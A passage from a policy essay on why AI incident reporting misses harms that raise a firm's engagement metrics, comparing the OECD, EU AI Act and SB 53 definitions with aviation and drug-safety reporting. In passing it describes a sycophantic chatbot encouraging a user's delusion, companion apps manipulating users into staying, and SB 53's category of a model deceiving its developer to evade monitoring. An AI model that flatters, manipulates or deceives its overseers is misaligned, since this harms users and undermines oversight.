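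The settlement's limits on use could cost Meta more than the payments. Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The states had questioned Meta in court about a weaker measure, an optional Instagram feature called "Take a Break". Only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document described in The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Even if those teenagers had all left Instagram, the time teenagers spent on it would have fallen by only 1.8%, assuming they were average users.

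If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and together paying the same amount. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026), Meta argued that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another. If so, a firm that acts alone lowers its own KPI without preventing much harm. This makes it harder for a firm to admit that its KPI is harmful, but it also gives every firm a convenient reason to wait. Common rules would reduce the loss to each firm because teenagers would have less reason to switch.

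### Research as evidence of knowledge

The jury in Los Angeles saw years of research and messages by Meta's staff. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes the evidence that had built up through leaks and lawsuits. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A presentation from March 2020 reported more narrowly that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The 2019 slide leaves out that condition and presents what girls said about their feelings as a causal claim. Colleagues might know how to read such a slide, but a jury could take it as the company's considered view.

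According to court filings, Instagram set a KPI target of 40 minutes of use per user per day in 2023 and planned to reach 46 minutes by 2026. Meta had also worked with the University of Chicago on Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. The survey found that common parental controls, including time limits, had little measurable effect on compulsive use, but Meta never published it. Together, these documents help a plaintiff show what the company was trying to increase and what it knew about the possible harm.

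How much a company may have to pay depends partly on what it knew. A court can find a company negligent over a danger it should have known about, but punitive damages require something worse than carelessness, such as ignoring a danger it did know about. Verdicts like the one in Los Angeles make harming users more expensive, which gives companies a reason to look for harm and stop it. But they also discourage companies from looking, because a written record of what they find could be used to show that they knew.

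The division of blame in Los Angeles may illustrate the second effect. Hindustan Times links Meta's 70% share to the internal documents shown at trial, most of which concerned Meta. If that is right, the company that left a fuller record of its research paid more. But the jurors could have had other reasons, including how Kaley used each app and how each company had designed its product. In Oakland, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, faced questions about documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teen safety. He said this was not a cover-up. Outsiders can't easily tell ordinary legal caution from concealment, and either could leave later investigators with a less complete record.

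A company could instead publish what it finds and warn its users. That would weaken any later claim that it had hidden the risk, and such claims can be expensive. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading consumers on privacy. However, publishing research does not protect a company from the claim that its design was negligent, and a warning that users take seriously will lower the KPI. If no one leaks and no law requires research, not doing the research is still cheaper in the short run. Meta will have less choice about this under the August settlement, because an independent auditor will have broad access to its information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

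### Firms that gave up part of a metric

Firms sometimes accept a fall in an important metric, so Premise 5 would be false if it meant that they never do. On 31 January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that changes to Facebook, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook had made these changes in the last quarter of 2017, before it announced MSI. Its revenue for that quarter was still 47% higher than a year earlier, so the loss of time did not bring a comparable loss of revenue.

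YouTube has changed its main measure more than once. In 2012 it switched its recommendations from maximising views to maximising watch time, and views immediately fell by about 20%, as its engineering head Cristos Goodrow recalled in a company blog post in 2021. YouTube later decided that watch time was not enough, so it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most people do not answer surveys, it trained a model to predict their ratings.

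Facebook and YouTube each gave up some of a metric, but they may have expected to make more money as a result. Walk recalls that when YouTube and Google experimented with advertising, they never maximised immediate revenue if this would do disproportionate damage to engagement or to advertisers' returns, an approach he calls "long-term greedy". A company with that attitude will correct a problem that would lose it money later, once it foresees the loss. It has much less reason to correct a harm that stays profitable, because it would not recover the lost profit. Neither Facebook's change nor YouTube's is a clear example of a company correcting that kind of harm.

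A firm that changes its metric as a matter of strategy also probably hasn't reported an incident. In an incident report, a firm would identify the harm, the people affected and the cause. Facebook said its change would make people's time on the site well spent, and YouTube said its change would serve viewers better. A careful reader could infer that the old metrics had rewarded videos that people did not value, but could not learn how many people were worse off or in what way. OpenAI came closer to a report when it withdrew its flattering model, because it named the fault and admitted a mistake.

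Without such an account, outsiders cannot easily check whether the new metric has the same weakness. Facebook introduced MSI the same month Zuckerberg announced the cut in time spent, and MSI too rewarded posts for the reactions they provoked. If the company had published what it had learned about viral videos, researchers might have asked early on what kind of comments MSI would encourage. Instead, the public learned what Facebook's staff had found about MSI more than three years later, when Haugen took the documents to the press.

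## What the definitions of an AI incident take in

Premise 6 is that reporting begins only once the firm has classified the event as an incident. Most of the definitions in use depend on harm, and none of the ones discussed here mentions a firm's metrics or requires the firm to regard the event as a failure. A definition that covered only malfunctions would exclude harm that raises the metric, no matter who did the classifying, because the system would have done what its owner wanted.

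Whether a definition includes a case depends on the kinds of harm and AI system it covers, the causal link it requires between them, and whether it counts harm that builds up over time. Three invented cases make the definitions easier to compare.

In the first case, a video app updates its recommender and watch time goes up. Over four months, the feed shows more and more self-harm videos to a 15-year-old who lingers on them, until she injures herself and needs hospital treatment. In the second, a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. The chatbot becomes more flattering and more people return to it each day, including a man who comes to believe, with its encouragement, that he has discovered a new law of physics. After three months, doctors admit him to a psychiatric ward. In the third, the lender described earlier adopts a new model that raises approvals and profits, although a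 fifth of the added borrowers default. Some of those who default lose the car they drove to work.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated" (quoted in Sidhu and colleagues). The words "alleged" and "implicated" make the causal test easy to meet. A newspaper report in which the girl's parents blame the feed, or the man's family blames the chatbot, would probably be enough.

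The lender's case is harder to include because the definition requires an event. Each repossession is an event, but it looks like ordinary bad luck until someone compares the default rates of the old and new borrowers, and only the lender has those figures.

The OECD's definition covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The word "use" brings in systems that work as intended, and "series of events" brings in four months of videos. The harm must belong to one of four groups:

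- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The girl's injuries and the man's illness clearly belong to the first group. The borrowers lost property, but under a contract they had signed, so the lender could argue that this is not harm to property as the OECD means it.

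AIAAC, an independent collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that comes to public attention as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and causes or could cause harm. Each hospital admission could count as the sudden event, and the months before it as the cause. The lender's case has no comparable moment because the defaults happen a few at a time over a year.

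In practice, AIAAIC is less strict than its definition, because it also collects controversies. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found entries about companies that had trained AI models on other people's work, and one about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. In their view, the journal entry would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. A news story about the lender could enter the collection the same way, without anyone having to decide whether the harm was sudden.

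### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Under Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" involving an AI system counts as a "serious incident" if it causes, even indirectly, one of four results: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is partly circular because it uses the word "incident", and Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of the laws they examined defines that word. But the phrase "incident or malfunctioning" suggests that an AI system can be involved in an incident without malfunctioning.

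Article 73, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places the duty to report on the provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must report to national authorities once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

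Only providers of high-risk systems have this duty. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product regulated by safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The provider is responsible for describing the intended purpose. Video feeds for entertainment and chatbots for general conversation fall outside all eight areas.

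The girl's and the man's injuries would otherwise meet the test of harm. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft counts hospitalisation and serious psychological conditions as serious harm to health. It also accepts indirect causes, including an AI output that contributes to harm through a human decision, as long as people used the system as intended or in a way the provider could have foreseen. Watching videos and chatting are plainly such uses.

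The lender's system qualifies because credit scoring is a high-risk use, but the harm probably does not. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. The draft guidance mentions a scoring system that excludes people because of their name or neighbourhood, and it limits reportable breaches of rights to serious ones that affect many people. This lender, however, approves too many loans. It also has not damaged the borrowers' property as the draft defines it, because the owner must no longer be able to use the property for its intended purpose, and a repossessed car still works. A borrower who became seriously ill because of the debt could meet the test for health, but someone would have to trace the illness back to a loan approved a year earlier.

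The AI Act also bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and these bans have applied since February 2025. A feed or chatbot that broke them would be illegal, but that alone would not make it a high-risk system whose provider has to report incidents.

### Duties for the most powerful models

The AI Act has a separate duty for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 55, companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If the flattering chatbot runs on such a model, the model's developer might have to report the man's psychosis.

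The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, whether "mental or physical". Companies then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Article 55 does not cover the feed or the lending model, because neither is a general-purpose model.

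This duty began on 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI therefore did not have to report GPT-4o's flattery under Article 55 when it withdrew the update in April 2025. A similar episode with a model released today could fall under the duty if it seriously harmed someone.

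American state laws on powerful AI are much narrower. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
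2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The man's psychosis is none of these. It is not a bodily injury, and it did not result from stolen weights or a loss of control, since the chatbot behaved as it was trained to. Even if he had died, his death alone would not have been the kind of catastrophe the law addresses. The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, requires no injury. This makes sense in a law meant to prevent disasters, because such deception may be an early warning of one. But it also means that the number of injured users does not by itself determine what a developer must report.

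New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues describe an earlier version, which set thresholds of 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people might conceivably reach the first threshold through separate cases, but the developer would have to add them up to find out.

The table compares the results. Where a cell names an element, that element fails or is in doubt, and the other elements qualify.

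| Definition or duty | Video feed | Flattering chatbot | Lending model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Included | Included | In doubt: time pattern |
| OECD | Included | Included | In doubt: harm |
| AIAAIC's definition of an incident | In doubt: time pattern | In doubt: time pattern | Excluded: time pattern |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Excluded: kind of system | Excluded: kind of system | Excluded: harm; also in doubt: time pattern |
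| AI Act, Article 55 | Excluded: kind of system | Included if the model poses a systemic risk | Excluded: harm and kind of system; also in doubt: time pattern |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Excluded: causal link and kind of system | Excluded: harm and causal link | Excluded: harm, causal link and kind of system |

The growth in the KPI does not decide the result in any of these cases. Under Article 55, the chatbot's developer could report that its model had probably contributed to a user's psychosis without mentioning how many people returned each day. It would have to acknowledge the injury and the likely link, but would not have to call the growth a failure. This weakens the strong version of the argument, that a firm would have to contradict its own idea of success before it could report anything.

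### Guidance that expects something to go wrong

A compliance officer deciding what to report will look at official examples as well as the definition. According to Hunton, another law firm, the examples of an incident or malfunction in the Commission's draft guidance include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. All of these are departures from how the system normally works or should work.

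The video feed would show few of these signs. It correctly predicted which videos the girl would watch, became more accurate as she watched more, and never went offline. "Unexpected behaviour" might apply, depending on what the company expected. The company expected the longer sessions it got and presumably did not expect to show a child hundreds of videos about self-harm, but someone would have to look at her feed to discover that it had.

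Advice on monitoring has a similar emphasis. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, Spain's AI regulator advises providers of high-risk systems to track indicators of how the system is working, so that they are ready for sudden changes in behaviour and performance problems. Regular tests measure qualities such as response time and accuracy. The guide also includes safety indicators, so a lender could choose to track how many borrowers lose their cars. But a lender that tracks only speed and accuracy could monitor its model conscientiously and find nothing wrong.

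Under the rules for regulated products, it matters whether harm comes from failure. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is high-risk even if its maker describes it purely as a way to save gas, because its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act keep this test and clarify that a system used only to optimise performance does not serve a safety function. An engagement optimiser that harms people by working well would not obviously meet either the failure test or the safety-function test, even if it were part of a regulated product.

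The Commission's draft guidance on incidents does not consistently require a malfunction. One of its examples is a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. Such a tool may be accurately reproducing the choices in its training data, and the employer may be pleased with how quickly it fills vacancies. The Commission still treats this as a possible serious incident because of its effect on the candidates. Without changing the definition, the Commission could add an example of a system that injures people while meeting its commercial targets.

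It may still be able to do so. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the Commission published only a draft the following month and took comments until 7 November. After the EU published its amendments to the AI Act in July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no final version had appeared. The draft also leaves out the duty in Article 55, for which the Commission published a separate reporting template in November 2025.

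### When the European duty begins

It is doubtful that any company has to report under Article 73 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Under the amended *Article 113*, the AI Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk and impose most of the duties on their providers start later. They start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

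Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists serious incident reporting as in force from 2 August 2026. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the August date as the start of the rules the EU had not delayed, rather than of the full high-risk regime. This most naturally means that the lender has no enforceable duty to report before December 2027.

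Its existing model may be exempt even then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the high-risk requirements apply to systems already on the market by that date only if they are substantially modified afterwards. A lender that retrains its model every few months might meet that condition.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now oversees AI systems built into very large online platforms, including feeds, and will receive serious incident reports from the providers it supervises. This would matter for the girl's case if recommenders were high-risk, but the Commission reviewed the list of high-risk uses in May 2026 and concluded that no immediate changes were necessary.

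### Harm without a date

The three cases are easier to classify than most harm of this kind, because someone ends up in hospital or loses a car. If the girl only slept badly and did worse at school, or the man only saw less of his friends, as people who spent more time with ChatGPT did in the trial by Fang and colleagues, the harm would not be serious enough for the AI Act. The OECD's word "circumstance" might still cover it, but most people who report incidents would not know what date to enter, because nobody could name the day on which the harm happened.

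Sidhu and colleagues also ask when a single incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. An update that makes a million users slightly lonelier could be one incident, a million incidents or none. If each user's harm is counted separately, none may be serious enough to report, even though together they may add up to a great deal of suffering. act legal notes that a provider may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. This would let a developer report 50 psychiatric crises together, but it does not help with harms that are too small to report separately.

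*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for concentrating on single occurrences with a single cause. The paper focuses mainly on harm that arises when several AI systems interact. One example is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without an explicit agreement between sellers. Each algorithm could be working as intended, and a seller would see higher prices that customers were still paying. Drivers pay the extra a little at a time, so a firm could mistake this harm, too, for good quarterly results.

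If the definition included every gradual harm, regulators would struggle to find the urgent cases among millions of minor ones, because almost any popular product leaves some of its users slightly worse off. It would make more sense to measure these harms as rates, through surveys or health statistics, than to record them individually. But the firm or a regulator has to decide in advance to collect the rates, because nobody can tell from an individual report that the average has changed.

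### How outside trackers classify such cases

The OECD's monitor applies the organisation's definition to news reports, and an AI system writes the explanation for each entry. One entry, *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content*, treats the companies' ordinary feeds as an incident. According to the entry, whistleblowers revealed that the companies had deliberately weakened moderation and put engagement first, so their algorithms amplified violence, exploitation and extremism. The explanation cites the companies' internal research as evidence of harm and does not claim that any system broke down.

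The OECD's entry *TikTok Withholds Algorithmic Safety Feature, Exposing Millions to Harmful Content* is close to the girl's case. It describes an experiment in which TikTok withheld a safety update to its recommender from 15 million American users, including a 16-year-old who had repeatedly received videos related to suicide and who died by suicide. The entry's explanation attributes the harm to the system's "use and malfunction (intentional withholding)".

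Deliberately withholding an update is not a malfunction. If the account is right, the older algorithm still worked as before, and people at TikTok decided who would keep it. The word "malfunction" was also unnecessary, because "use" is enough to meet the OECD's definition. A reader who took it literally would look for a technical fault instead of asking the more useful question of why the company chose to leave so many people on the older version. Companies routinely withhold updates from some users in A/B tests, but 15 million people is more than ten times the 1.2 million per arm in the earlier example of a test for a rare harm.

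The two entries are good evidence that the OECD's definition can cover a feed that works as designed, but much weaker evidence of what happened. The AI-written explanations state that the algorithms directly caused the harm, with more confidence than whistleblowers' accounts or a lawsuit can justify. The OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's information as its official view. Both entries, like the one on Meta's scam advertising, also depend on information that came out through insiders or litigation.

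A more careful classification comes from Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. After studying more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, she identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three involve an intention to harm: systems designed for harmful purposes ("harm by design"), misuse by users, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional:

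- AI failures, in which a system makes errors, malfunctions, performs worse over time or produces biased output
- failures of human oversight, in which the people supervising a system miss its mistakes or do not overrule it
- integration harm, a side effect of deploying a working system in a particular setting

The video feed fits best under integration harm. One of Hoffmann's examples of this harm is an algorithm Starbucks used to schedule staff according to expected customer numbers. It served the company's interest in lower costs, but workers got their shifts at short notice and their hours varied dramatically from week to week. In both cases, the system was designed for a commercial goal that left out the people it affected. But Hoffmann attributes integration harm to a mismatch between a system and its setting, whereas the video company built its recommender for the same app where it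 did the harm.

The classification also depends on what the firm intended. Hoffmann lists Amazon's search engine under integration harm because its normal operation had the side effect of promoting products containing vaccine misinformation. She lists Amazon India under harm by design because it allegedly rigged its search results to favour its own products. If the video company found out that its feed was injuring teenagers and kept it because watch time was rising, the case would move closer to harm by design. It would not fit perfectly there either, since the company wanted the watch time and only tolerated the injuries.

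Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness somewhere in the middle. Because outsiders rarely know how a company made its decisions, she assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable way to avoid accusing companies without proof, but it also means that harm a firm knowingly allowed to continue for profit will be classified as unintentional until evidence such as leaked documents emerges.

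The flattering chatbot could fit either of two categories. OpenAI called its flattering update a mistake, which would make the behaviour an AI failure. If a company were satisfied with the same behaviour, the system would have worked as intended, and the man's psychosis would be an integration harm. The classification would therefore depend on the firm's opinion of its own product, even if the conversations and the injury were identical. Hoffmann leaves out the slower effects of AI companions on people's relationships because they rarely appear as individual incidents.

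If the lender's model underestimated how many of the added borrowers would default, that was an AI failure. If the model predicted the defaults correctly and the lender approved the loans because they were profitable anyway, the model made no error. The closest category is then integration harm, although the lender expected the defaults and priced them in.

AI failures were the largest group in a random sample of 200 incidents that Hoffmann classified, contributing to 89 of them. The sample can't establish that systems do most of their harm by failing, because the database depends on journalism, and Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents less spectacular mechanisms such as integration harm. A reporter can write about a self-driving car's crash the same day, but would need a lender's own records to discover that its new model had raised defaults.

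## Voluntary and self-assessed reporting, and the alternatives

The definitions in laws and databases do not require a firm to call its growth a failure, but the firm usually applies them itself. Sidhu and colleagues find that regulations and standards typically make the companies that develop, provide or deploy an AI system mainly responsible for monitoring it. A company with a legal duty to report can therefore still decide for itself whether there is anything to report.

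### Four chances multiplied

The chance that a firm reports a harm is the product of its chances of noticing it, classifying it as a failure, escalating it and disclosing it:

P(report) = P(notice) × P(classify) × P(escalate) × P(disclose)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. P(escalate), for example, is the chance that a warning reaches someone with authority once a staff member has called the event a failure.

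Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers in the table are invented. They compare 1,000 intrusions, in which a company's AI system breaks into someone else's computers, with 1,000 cases of harm that raises the metric.

| Event and reporting rule | Notice | Classify | Escalate | Disclose | Reports per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, voluntary reporting | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 342 |
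| Harm that raises the metric, voluntary reporting | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Intrusion, with immunity | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 684 |
| Harm that raises the metric, with immunity | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Harm that raises the metric, with immunity and an outside failure criterion | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 256.5 |

Under voluntary reporting, regulators hear about 342 intrusions and about three of the other harms. If a new law promised immunity to firms that report, and firms then disclosed everything that reaches senior management, both numbers would double. Regulators would still hear about 127 times as many intrusions as other harms. A failure criterion that the firm does not set would make far more difference, raising the number of other harms reported to about 257. The firm would miss most of the rest because nobody noticed them.

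Mandatory reporting does no better than immunity if the firm decides what counts as an incident. Both raise P(disclose) but leave P(classify) at 0.02. The firm can report every event it considers an incident and still omit nearly all the harm that came with growth.

Fines could raise P(classify) if a regulator could check the firm's judgement. If the risk of a fine made staff look harder at good results and raised P(classify) from 0.02 to 0.2, the firm would report 54 harms instead of 5.4. On the strong reading of the argument, P(classify) is zero and no fine could raise it, but OpenAI's withdrawal of HH suggests it is above zero for at least one firm.

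The 50% chance of disclosure is probably generous. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its editors began tagging public acknowledgements by the organisations involved in 2023, and only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have one. Some of the others involved deepfakes by unknown makers, who were unlikely to respond. But the researchers also found few formal responses from major technology companies that had both built and deployed the system. The press had already reported these incidents, so the companies had less to lose by acknowledging them than by revealing something new.

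In 2026, AI companies disclosed some serious failures that nobody had counted as growth. Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, and OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### Aviation and a shared idea of failure

Voluntary reporting has a good record in aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the country had no national system for warning other pilots.

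The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites it as an example of confidential reporting. Reports go to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA, which regulates airlines, generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report within ten days.

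Aviation's main problem was getting people to disclose incidents. A crew usually knows when it has nearly hit a mountain, and pilots, airlines and regulators all agree that something has gone wrong. Pilots also want the danger fixed because they may have to fly the same approach again. But they had nowhere safe to send a report, and they feared punishment. The new system addressed both obstacles. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind work well for risks that regulators and industry share an interest in addressing.

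A company whose chatbot brings people back by flattering them shares far fewer interests with a regulator. Immunity would encourage it to disclose failures it had recognised, but it may not have recognised the flattery as a failure.

However, AI incident reporting could adopt aviation's practice of taking reports from individuals. A pilot can report exhaustion from a tight schedule even if the airline is pleased with how many flights it gets from each crew. Testers and researchers could likewise file confidential reports about AI models. The OpenAI staff who found HH too eager to please could have filed one before the launch, without first persuading the company that a model with better A/B results was a worse product.

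### Drug safety and harm from a product that works

American rules define an adverse drug event as any unwelcome medical event associated with the use of a drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, so reporting one does not require a finding that the product failed. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected events within 15 days, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

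For example, a blood thinner prevents strokes by making blood clot less easily, and this intended effect can also cause dangerous bleeding. Every prescription adds to the manufacturer's sales, but the manufacturer still has to record the bleeding. It can do so without calling the drug or its sales a failure.

Regulators then look for patterns. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System accepts reports from the public, and officials compare how often a condition appears with the expected rate. They could investigate excess myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination without first deciding that the vaccines had failed.

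Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose something similar for AI. People affected by a particular system would report bad experiences with it, an administrator would combine the reports, and certain patterns would lead to action. The researchers knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI. In one of their examples, OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT and restores an earlier version if the new one proves dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI would still decide how much sycophancy is too much. In another example, a non-profit collects reports about a bank's lending algorithm, so the bank has no part in interpreting them.

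User reports can help even if few users file them. If one in 100 harmed people reported, the 1,000 harms in the table would produce ten reports, nearly twice as many as the firm would file with immunity. But people who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to complain about it. It would therefore help, as Dai and colleagues suggest, to also accept reports from relatives and friends, who may notice that someone has stopped seeing friends or has come to believe something bizarre.

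Drug safety reporting also has gaps that AI reporting would inherit. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Individual reports are also poor at revealing an increase in something common. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial comparing it with a placebo found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Someone who grows lonelier while using a chatbot likewise has little reason to suspect the chatbot.

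### Counts required by law

A law can avoid relying on a firm's judgment of whether something went wrong by requiring the firm to count specific events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does this for companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, such as a suicide hotline, whether or not they think anything went wrong. The office will publish the data.

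The count is easy to collect, but it measures how often the operator responds to distress, not how much harm its chatbot does. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. The first detects 900 and reports 900 referrals, while the second detects 300 and reports 300. The second company looks safer because its software misses more people. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should narrow these differences but will not remove them.

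The report may contain only the number of referrals and descriptions of the operator's safety protocols, so readers will not learn how many people used the product. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how many people use a system, how often it harms them and how likely anyone is to record the harm. If referrals rise from 10,000 to 15,000 while the number of users doubles, the rate per user falls by a quarter, but someone who sees only the referrals would conclude that the problem had grown by half.

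The July 2025 version of the bill would have required operators to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). It would also have required operators to undergo independent audits and take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use. The final law contains none of these requirements. The count of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have been the most informative, because it records what the product did.

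Trade groups had objected that the bill's definition was too broad and would cover general-purpose chatbots. They argued that reports and audits would then add significant costs with little benefit to users. They had a point about scope, because a chatbot that runs practice job interviews might count as meeting someone's social needs. But people also form attachments to general-purpose chatbots, so excluding them would leave out some of the harm the bill's author wanted to prevent.

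Other states have begun to regulate engagement itself. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes new laws in Oregon and Washington as extending California's approach to engagement optimisation and design. According to an analysis by the Oregon Legislature, the Oregon bill requires a yearly public count of crisis referrals and bans the use of rewards or emotional manipulation to prolong engagement. The guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps could plausibly break such a ban. A company would then have to consider whether a message was manipulative even if it improved the KPI. However, Oregon relies partly on lawsuits by people who suffered a loss, and someone who was talked into staying another hour may have trouble proving one.

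### The attorneys general and outside auditors

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which put officials from most of the country on record as treating sycophancy as a harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* also names Anthropic, Apple and the companion app Replika as recipients. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists the events that prompted the letter, including suicides, domestic violence and hospitalisations for psychosis.

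Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports that the attorneys general asked for safety tests, permanent on-screen warnings, named executives with responsibility for the problem and well-documented recall procedures. They also wanted companies to treat mental health incidents much as they treat security breaches, and to publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs, as Storyboard18 reports. The comparison is useful because a company has to disclose a theft of customer data even when its sales are rising.

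The attorneys general warned in the letter that the companies might be breaking existing laws. The letter is a request, so its force depends on their power to sue under those laws. The companies could accept the easier requests and ignore the rest. OpenAI had already promised launch tests for sycophancy, but in the same month as the letter, Altman called for better use of user signals in his "code red" memo.

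One of the harder requests was for outside auditors who could test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Such an auditor could call a popular model harmful even if its maker disagreed. If auditors only checked a company's incident log against its own definition, they would approve a log that left the harm out.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies' most prominent commitment so far. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary but provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee. How useful it is for addressing harm that raises a company's core success metric will depend on whether the auditor is allowed to decide what to examine.

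### Risk assessment under the Digital Services Act

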